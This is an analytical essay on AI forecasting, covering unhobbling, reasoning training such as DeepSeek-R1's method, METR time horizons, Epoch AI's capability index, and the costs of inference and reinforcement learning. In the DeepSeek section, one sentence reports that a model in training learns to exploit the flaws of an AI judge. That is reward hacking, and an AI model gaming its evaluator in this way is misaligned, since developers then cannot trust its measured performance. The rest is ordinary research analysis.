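Three months before o1 came out, Aschenbrenner (2024) included gains like these in his timeline in *Situational Awareness*. He divided progress into three parts. Training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, mainly because companies were spending more, and better algorithms added about another half. He called the third part "unhobbling". He thought models had learned abilities they couldn't use because of the way people ran them, and that chain-of-thought, tools, scaffolds and some further training would make those abilities usable.

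| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | From text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

He compared the first jump to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student, and thought a second jump of the same size could take models to the level of an expert. He therefore called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", defining AGI as an AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

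His five orders of magnitude don't include unhobbling, which he found hard to put on the same scale but judged to be at least roughly as important as compute or algorithms. As evidence, he cited gains of more than tenfold from chain-of-thought on mathematics and reasoning, and the result in which GPT-3.5 with a scaffold beat GPT-4. He also cited the survey by Davidson and colleagues, which already included that scaffold result, so much of his numerical case has the same weaknesses as theirs. Separate evidence came from METR's agent tasks, which GPT-4 completed 5% of the time in its raw form, 20% after OpenAI's further training, and nearly 40% with better training, tools and scaffolding.

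Unhobbling mattered to his forecast mostly because it would change what a model could be used for. He thought a more knowledgeable GPT-4 would still be a chatbot. To work like a remote employee, it would need background knowledge about its job, the ability to use a computer as people do, and far more time to think. He estimated that GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens coherently, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, and that using millions would be equivalent to months.

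He based a possible conversion rate on the board game Hex, where 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play could replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If language models behaved similarly, four orders of magnitude more compute spent on thinking might be worth about three orders of magnitude more training compute.

### The objections, and what has happened since

In one of the more detailed replies that summer, *AI Timelines and National Security*, Trent Kannegieter (2024) argued that unhobbling assumed judgement that models lacked. Access to the web doesn't help a model that can't tell which page to trust, and a chain of thought helps only if the model chooses the right sub-questions and answers each one correctly. He also argued that high-quality training text could run out by about 2028, and that nobody knew how to stop models from making things up.

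His argument about judgement fits the agents of 2023 well, but it treats judgement as fixed, and reasoning training improves the choice of steps he was worried about. His evidence is also out of date. He cited a best AI score of 43% on the ARC puzzles, compared with 84% for people. The best models now score far higher than that even on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series.

Aschenbrenner also took the shortage of data seriously and expected companies to find a way around it, which they seem to have done at least in part. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress to better data, including text that models generate for training other models.

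Another weakness of the unhobbling idea is that it's hard to test. If GPT-4 failed at something a high-school student could do, Aschenbrenner could say the model had the ability but something was holding it back. An enhancement that works supports this claim, but one that fails doesn't refute it, because a better one might still turn up.

He had suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to think for longer, planning and correcting their own errors, and within months o1 did much the same. In Epoch AI's comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking wrote roughly 20 to 60 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the exchange rate from Hex, that should be worth 12 to 30 times more training compute. The central estimate is a little lower, at 10 times, and about half of that gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from training rather than longer thinking.

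Compute has followed Aschenbrenner's trend less closely. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on further training of a smaller model. Software has probably improved faster than Aschenbrenner assumed. *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He assumed about threefold, though he counted unhobbling separately.

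The overall pace of progress he predicted has therefore held up better than his account of what would drive it. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his main predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four were still open or too early to grade. The date he predicted for AGI is a year away.

### A one-time shift or a faster rate?

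Suppose a milestone requires five orders of magnitude more effective compute, and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. The milestone is then five years away. A technique discovered now with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 would leave four orders of magnitude to go, so the milestone would arrive in four years. If new enhancements instead added half an order of magnitude every year, growth would rise to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year and the milestone would arrive in about 3.3 years.

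The one-time discovery brings the milestone closer by the same amount of time however far away it is. Steady additions speed up progress, which shortens the wait by a fixed share, in this case a third.

| Distance to the milestone | No enhancements | One tenfold gain | Half an order of magnitude more each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude | 2 years | 1 year | 1.3 years |
| 3 | 3 years | 2 years | 2 years |
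| 5 | 5 years | 4 years | 3.3 years |
| 10 | 10 years | 9 years | 6.7 years |

For a nearby milestone, the single gain is worth more. Beyond three orders of magnitude, the faster rate wins by a growing margin.

How many years a one-time gain saves also depends on the underlying pace:

years saved = log₁₀(gain) / orders of magnitude per year

The faster AI is already progressing, the less time a single technique saves. Cotra's 2020 report assumed growth of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year after 2025. At that pace, a tenfold gain saves two and a half years and a doubling saves nine months. At Aschenbrenner's one order of magnitude a year, a tenfold gain saves one year and a doubling saves about four months. If compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year and software by a whole one, as in Epoch AI's best guess, a tenfold gain saves eight months and a doubling saves two.

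In the early years, a one-time shift and a faster rate can look the same. Enhancements worth half an order of magnitude a year add up to a tenfold gain after two years, and a forecaster in the second year has the same data whether they then stop or continue. If they stop, the milestone in the example arrives after four years, just as it would after a single discovery. If they continue, it arrives after 3.3 years.

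There is evidence for both. Choosing the most common of many answers is an obvious trick, and Davidson and colleagues doubt that a much better version exists. But they also found techniques that built on earlier ones. The verifier trained on marked steps, for instance, gained its factor of 8 over an earlier kind of verifier, and LATS outperformed several previous agents.

Aschenbrenner thought that unhobbling gains were "likely finite". He expected progress to be several times slower after the early 2030s, when companies could no longer increase their spending so fast. This hardly affects his own forecast, because he expected AGI before the gains ran out, but it matters a great deal to someone who thinks AGI is ten orders of magnitude of compute away.

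A single discovery can also show up in the data as a steady rate of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, which replaced an older design around 2018. The transformer's advantage grows with training compute. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses, it was 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the advantage grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025 only because models got bigger, a common way of measuring algorithmic progress would record an improvement of about 40% a year, even if nobody had invented anything in that time.

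The same could be true of chain-of-thought, which helped large models a lot but didn't help small ones. Part of any yearly gain attributed to better reasoning may come from this one 2022 idea helping more as models grow. The gain is real, but it would stop growing if models stopped getting larger.

Other gains shrink with scale. GPT-6 Astra, for example, came up with much of the Schema harness's method by itself. A technique brings a milestone forward only if it still helps the model that reaches that milestone, and many of today's scaffolds may be unnecessary by then.

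Forecasters also risk counting enhancements twice. Epoch AI's tenfold figure for software is meant to include training after the main run, so adding another half an order of magnitude a year for reasoning would count some of the same progress again. The problem is worse with the highest estimates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares how much training compute successive models needed to reach the same scores. In the discussion, a reader objected that later models are more likely to have reasoning training. The author replied that this was algorithmic progress like any other, but conceded that the comparison might be unfair if those models were making up for less training compute by thinking longer.

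## Did progress speed up once models were trained to reason?

AI began to improve faster at mathematics and programming in 2024, at about the time developers began to train models to reason. METR's time horizon went from doubling every seven months to doubling roughly every four, and Epoch AI's index of model ability began to rise nearly twice as fast. Training models to reason probably caused much of the speedup, since it produced large gains even when the base model stayed the same. It is less clear that AI also improved faster at work that software can't grade.

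### Training on problems with checkable answers

OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, so the best-documented case is DeepSeek's. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two reasoning models that they trained from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. For R1-Zero, the simpler of the two, they used no human examples of reasoning. They took problems in areas such as mathematics, programming and logic, and repeated this procedure 10,400 times:

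1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. The prompt asks for reasoning and then an answer, but gives no advice on how to reason.
2. Software scores each attempt by comparing the final answer with the known one, or by running the model's program on test cases. The model also earns credit for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer.
3. The software works out how each attempt did relative to the others at the same problem.
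4. Training adjusts the parameters to make the text of the better attempts more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in step 3 uses the formula

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is about +3.9, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

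The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes attempts in groups of 16, every attempt will fail in 85% of groups. This may be why reasoning training took off only in 2024, although prompted chain-of-thought dates from 2022. Earlier models made too many mistakes per step to reach the right answer often enough.

During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote. Its responses also got much longer, although nobody rewarded length, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to check its own work. But part of the late improvement came from doubling the maximum response length after about 8,200 steps, when both the score and the length of responses jumped.

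R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the researchers began with a few thousand readable examples and then used reinforcement learning. They collected about 600,000 correct reasoning samples from the resulting model and trained on these and 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other tasks. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness. Renting the chips for both models would have cost about $294,000, not counting the base model.

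The table compares R1 with V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model from the same base, and compares o1 with GPT-4o, its likely counterpart. Scores are percentages.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 9.3 | 79.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 32.9 | 63.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 49.9 | 75.7 |
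| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 38.8 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 38.2 | 47.0 |
| MMLU (exams in dozens of subjects) | 88.5 | 90.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

The gains are very large on programming contest problems but modest on fixing real bugs. Guo and colleagues say they did little reinforcement learning on bug fixes because testing a change to a large program takes a long time, and they expected more of this training to help. They also avoided using another AI model to judge the reasoning, because a model in training learns to exploit the judge's flaws. Without such a judge, the method is hard to apply to tasks such as writing.

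### What o1 and o3 added

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it published two graphs showing that the model's accuracy on AIME problems rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the time the finished model spent thinking. In both graphs, multiplying the compute by a given factor added roughly the same number of points each time. At the time, many people thought that progress from bigger base models was stalling, and the graphs showed two other ways to improve models with more compute. They also implied that each further gain of the same size would take several times as much compute as the last.

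OpenAI announced o3 only three months later. It reported that the model scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that earlier models had almost entirely failed to solve, though OpenAI had been involved in creating the benchmark. o3 also passed ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet had designed to be easy for people and hard for language models. The ARC-AGI-1 result required a great deal of reasoning, which 80,000 Hours says cost $4,500 per question. It reports that a year later OpenAI matched the performance for $11.

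### The forecasts of early 2025

Chollet had been one of the best-known sceptics of language models, which he thought mostly reapplied patterns from their training text. After testing o3, he didn't think it was AGI, but he called it a surprising and important advance because it could adapt to new kinds of task in a way that earlier GPT models could not.

The heads of the leading companies went further. In November 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the rate of progress would continue. In January 2025 he wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said AGI could arrive in as little as ten years, now said three to five. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected a "country of geniuses in a data centre" within two or three years.

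These three men ran companies that sold AI and needed enormous investment, so they had a commercial reason to sound optimistic. They had also seen results that outsiders hadn't. Altman gave no date, and the other two didn't explain how they got from reasoning models to theirs. Chollet's change of view is better evidence, because o3's result counted against his earlier position. He started an AI company in January 2025, but it was looking for a different route to AGI, so it had little to gain from his praise of o3.

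Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made a more explicit case that spring for AGI by about 2030, meaning roughly AI that matches people at most knowledge work. He named four drivers of progress: larger base models, reinforcement learning for reasoning, longer thinking time and agent scaffolding. Two of these are forms of chain-of-thought, which therefore had a larger part in his argument than in most forecasts from 2023. He expected all four to continue until at least 2028, and extrapolated to models that could complete projects of several weeks by themselves. He argued that spending and research staff could no longer grow so fast around 2030, so AGI would either arrive by about then or take much longer.

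Todd works for a charity that has no AI product to sell but encourages people to work on the risks of AI. His case is weakest where he extrapolates from well-defined tasks to whole jobs. He acknowledged that AI might fail at vague work that requires a lot of background knowledge, and remain a tool.

According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus's forecast date for strong AGI was July 2031 at the start of 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, added to the excitement about AI that April. Forecasts lengthened again later in the year, and the Metaculus date moved to November 2033.

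### Measuring ability in human working time

Todd's extrapolation relied on METR's time horizon data, which cover a much longer period than reasoning models have existed. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, picking out a particular kind of file from a list of four, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a script to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes, and making a financial program run 30 times as fast takes eight hours.

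Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. Each AI model, in a simple scaffold, then attempted every task about eight times. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The fitted parameters are β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero, so the model has a 50% chance of success.

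The tasks that models in the study could do 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could do 50% of the time. If the factor is five, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of 24-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how long tasks take people, though it is commonly misread as how long the model works. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person. The people METR timed had never seen the code before, so the horizon does not represent two hours of an experienced employee's work. When Kwa and colleagues tested some real issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. On that comparison, a two-hour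 horizon corresponds to roughly 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work.

### From seven months to four

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days on average. But o3 was clearly above the trend line, and Kwa and colleagues suspected that growth had been faster since 2024.

In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised version of the measure with 228 tasks. It includes 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14, and shows the faster trend more clearly.

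| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the first row of version 1.1 includes some results from the original tasks. The two columns of doubling times differ mostly because the tasks changed. On the new set, two versions of GPT-4 did much worse than before and GPT-5 did much better, which makes the line between them steeper.

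Most of the growth in version 1.1 came after GPT-4o, which did hardly better than GPT-4 had done a year earlier.

| Model | Released | Horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 7 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
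| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. That is slower than the 89-day doubling time in version 1.1, but almost twice as fast as the trend METR first published.

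Kwa and colleagues at METR read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it kept repeating an action that hadn't worked, while o1 failed that way only twice. The most common problem for o1 was giving up too early. Auto-GPT also often got stuck repeating failed actions, so reasoning training seems to have supplied some of the judgement it lacked, though o1 may have improved for other reasons too.

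### How far to trust the trend

The horizon of any one model is quite uncertain, especially near the top of the range. METR (2026) examined this in March, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, cut the model's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which it did unusually well.

Failing short tasks can also raise a model's measured horizon. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon would have been lower, at 9 hours. The formula treats very short tasks as almost certain successes, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves reduce the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

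The human times are rough as well. METR estimates that most individual times are within a factor of three of the true value. In version 1.1, people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR's staff had estimated the times for the rest. The longest estimates are probably too long, and correcting them might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

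The doubling time is more trustworthy than the individual horizons, because an error that affects all models alike moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend under many assumptions about how long the tasks take people. Individual horizons moved by as much as a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks, and this would distort the slope. This possible bias remains untested.

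A more serious objection is that equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps are tenfold. Models improving at a constant rate would therefore appear to speed up between 3 and 30 minutes. The best models crossed that range between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the trend steepened.

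The easy stretch probably exaggerates the jump in 2024, but it can't explain all of the faster growth. In the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the time horizon rose from one hour to more than five, a doubling every 3.7 months. Most of that rise was within the hard stretch, where growth should have fallen back to its old pace if the easy stretch were the whole explanation.

### The change of slope in Epoch AI's index

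The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader than the time horizon because it combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Its statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so a good score on a hard benchmark counts for more. The points have no natural unit, but for reference, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150.

Epoch AI found that the best available score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which was above the earlier trend and five points higher than GPT-6 Astra's previous record. GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied it. Claude Fable 5.2's record came 15 months after GPT-5, a pace of about 19 points a year, though a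 rate between two chosen models is only a rough guide.

An apparent change of slope can come from fitting a flexible curve to a few points. To guard against this, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted results they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. It did this for four measures: the ECI, the time horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

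On the first three measures, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted results best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted results best, so there was no sign of a speed-up. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models much for that setting. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

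### Other explanations

80,000 Hours raises the possibility that progress on the ECI followed a single straight line all along, because there are few data points from 2022 and 2023 and the early scores are very uncertain. Epoch AI's tests make a single line unlikely for mathematics and programming since 2023, but they are less clear about whether the change was sudden. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, and a gradual acceleration would leave less for reasoning training to explain. The index also changed slope about five months before o1-preview came out, though with so few models, that may only mean that the date of the change is imprecise.

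The best evidence that reasoning training itself caused a jump is the gap between R1-Zero's performance before and after that training. A better base model can't explain the gap, because the base model was the same throughout. Better base models certainly contributed to progress too, since they make reasoning training possible and kept improving after 2024.

More spending is harder to separate from the techniques. Companies were already increasing training compute more than fourfold a year before 2024, so continued growth at that rate wouldn't make progress faster. But they began using compute for reasoning training and long thinking, which had previously used almost none. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. That growth helps explain how developers can run agents that think for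 longer in 2026, but it came too late to have caused the change in 2024.

Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement came from longer thinking. Epoch AI compared Claude models and attributed about equal shares of the gain to thinking time and reasoning training, while 80,000 Hours attributes more than two-thirds to thinking time. The split affects how long the gains can last, because users pay for thinking time with every answer.

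The choice of benchmarks is the strongest reason to doubt a general speed-up. As Epoch AI points out, the three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, which developers have targeted and which software can mark automatically. R1 shows the same unevenness within a single model. Models also did worse than people on some of METR's newest tasks, which call for judgement. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

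By 2026, AI itself may also have been speeding up progress. Newsroom America reports that a METR study, published in heavily redacted form, found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. This could help explain why progress has stayed fast, but it is unlikely to explain the change in 2024, when models could complete only tasks of a few minutes.

### A jump and a steeper line

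Epoch AI's two trend lines suggest that reasoning training brought both a one-time jump and a faster rate of progress. Epoch's estimate of a tenfold compute-equivalent gain compares models from just before and just after the change, so it mostly measures the jump, which equals about eight months of progress at the recent pace.

If the faster rate lasts, it would roughly halve the time needed to reach month-long tasks. Going from a two-hour horizon, roughly o3's, to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, takes about 6.4 doublings. That would take nearly four years at seven months per doubling, but just under two years at 3.6 months.

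## Can the gains continue, or do they run out of computing power?

Computing power limits how far developers can extend thinking time and reasoning training, but by late 2026 that limit had not visibly slowed progress. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made the best-known case for a slowdown in a series of essays in late 2025. He argued that most of the improvement in reasoning models came from longer thinking, which costs money at every use, and that reinforcement learning would soon be too expensive to scale up. Epoch AI replied that the price of any given ability falls several-fold a year. This is a good answer on thinking time, because it means high prices would delay progress by a few years rather than stop it, but neither side has much data on training.

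### How much of the gain came from longer thinking

Reasoning training improves a model's answers at a fixed length and also lets it make good use of a much longer chain of thought. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord separates the two effects using Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he assumes was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

1. He plots the reasoning model's score at several thinking budgets against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale. The points lie close to a straight line.
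2. He reads off the line what the reasoning model would score if it wrote as little as the older model did.
3. He credits training with the gap between that score and the older model's score.
4. He credits longer thinking with the rest of the improvement, up to the best score.

| Test | Points from training | Points from longer thinking | Share from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
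| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI got its roughly even split from the same two models by attributing to training the advantage that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has with thinking switched off. But even with thinking off, the model writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and Ord attributes the benefit of those extra tokens to longer thinking. They also used different units. Epoch AI compared equivalent amounts of training compute, while Ord compared percentage points.

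Ord's split shows who pays for the computing behind the gain better than it shows what caused the gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would presumably not have gained 28 points by writing 30 times as much, so without the training, most of the improvement in both columns would disappear. The table also covers only one pair of models. Ord says that comparing later generations would be more informative, but that outsiders lack the data.

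### A minute of thinking for everyone

The cost of having a model think before it answers depends heavily on how many people it does this for. Suppose a company answers a billion questions a day. A direct answer takes 500 tokens, and a model that thinks first writes 50 tokens a second. One chip, serving many users at once, produces 1,000 tokens a second and rents for $2 an hour. These round numbers are invented, though $2 is a typical rental price.

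| Thinking time | Tokens per answer | Chips needed | Cost per answer | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 5,800 | 0.03 cents | $0.1 billion |
| 1 minute | 3,500 | 41,000 | 0.2 cents | $0.7 billion |
| 10 minutes | 30,500 | 350,000 | 1.7 cents | $6 billion |
| 100 minutes | 300,500 | 3.5 million | 17 cents | $61 billion |

The first minute of thinking multiplies the cost by seven, but the starting cost is so low that the company needs only about 35,000 more chips. Increasing the thinking time another hundredfold would take about 3.5 million chips, 17 times as many as xAI used to train Grok 4. It would also cost more than Anthropic's total spending on computing, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at close to $40 billion a year in late 2026. This is why 80,000 Hours describes the jump in thinking time in 2024 and 2025 as largely a one-off. The world's capacity to run agents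 grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in thinking time would take about three years, even if the number of users stayed the same.

But the last row is unaffordable only because every question gets the same treatment. A company would pay 17 cents for an answer that saves an engineer an afternoon. The limit therefore matters most for everyday use by hundreds of millions of people, and much less for the first AI that can do valuable research, the milestone many forecasters care about.

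### What an agent costs per hour

Agents do long and valuable work, so the question for them is whether they stay cheaper than people. METR's time horizons don't answer this, because METR lets each model use tokens until its performance levels off, whatever the bill. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord uses a METR chart of time horizon against spending to estimate

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's time horizon / length of that horizon

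Task length is measured in human working time. A human software engineer on the chart costs about $120 an hour. Grok 4 costs 40 cents an hour at the task length where it is cheapest, but $13 an hour near its limit. OpenAI's o3 costs $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 near its limit, which is nearly three times the human rate for a task it fails half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, in which case practical use of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

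He also cautions that the chart covers few models and that the correlation depends a good deal on OpenAI's newer ones. METR had estimated those models' prices from o1's, so the true costs could be several times lower.

A rising bill can also mean that agents are doing bigger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for measuring an agent's cost as a share of what a person would charge. If an agent spends $3 on a one-hour task and its successor spends $24 on an eight-hour task, the bill has risen eightfold, but both agents cost 2.5% of the human price. Progress can continue while that share stays low. If the successor had spent $480, half the human price, there would be little room for the share to rise like that again. The article suggests that progress in 2025 probably came mostly without such a rise, but it illustrates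 the argument with invented data.

The records of METR's individual runs support that suspicion. At list prices for tokens, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. His figure is higher because the budget must also cover successes on much longer tasks, which raise a model's measured horizon too. Across successive models, successful runs near the horizon cost about 3% of the human price, with no upward trend. Successful runs are probably cheaper than typical ones, so 3% may be too low. But horizons still doubled about every three months when runs that cost more than a thirty-second of the human price counted as failures. The claim that agents are becoming more expensive is therefore the weakest part of Ord's case.

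### The falling price of a given ability

Ord's analysis of agents also covers only models that were among the best when they were released. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that this leaves out how quickly an ability gets cheaper once a model has it.

The clearest example is ARC-AGI-1. In late 2024, a preview version of o3 solved about 76% of the puzzles at $27 each. A second setting used 172 times as much compute, or roughly $4,500 a puzzle, and solved 88%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* puts the cost of a human solver at about $5 a puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5% for about $11 a puzzle. OpenAI said this was roughly 390 times cheaper than o3's higher-compute setting, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. The AI still cost about twice as much as a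 person, but the price was no longer prohibitive.

Developers bring the price down by training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones (distillation) and by training models to reason more concisely. Chips and the software that runs models on them also keep improving. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the price fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

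Estimates of the general trend vary. Epoch AI's reply to Ord put the fall in costs very roughly at 5 to 10 times a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) separately arrived at the same range. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* implies a 64-fold fall each year on two programming benchmarks. In a more systematic estimate for Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the price of a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games falls about 13-fold a year. An early-2025 version of o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question, and under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

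The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to about 5-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins and doesn't free any chips. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the trend. Epoch AI notes that distilled models do unusually well on them but tend to be more brittle, and that a model below some minimum size probably can't be a good general agent. Companies that use agents also pay for retries and human checking, and those costs may not fall as fast.

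With these reservations, the trend gives a rough idea of how long a high price delays the use of a new ability:

delay in years = log(price now / affordable price) / log(yearly fall)

An agent that costs 100 times too much when it first appears becomes affordable after 1.8 years if prices fall 13-fold a year, and after 2.9 years if they fall fivefold. Ord allowed for such a delay, saying users would need to wait for prices to come down. Expensive reasoning therefore delays the wide use of an ability by a couple of years after its first demonstration, or by less if the first users are AI companies that would pay far more than a human salary for faster research.

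### How much reinforcement learning buys

If thinking time gets too expensive to extend, a developer could put more compute into reinforcement learning for reasoning instead. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord argues that this is a poor substitute. He compares two graphs OpenAI published with o1, in which 100 times more compute for thinking raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times more training compute.

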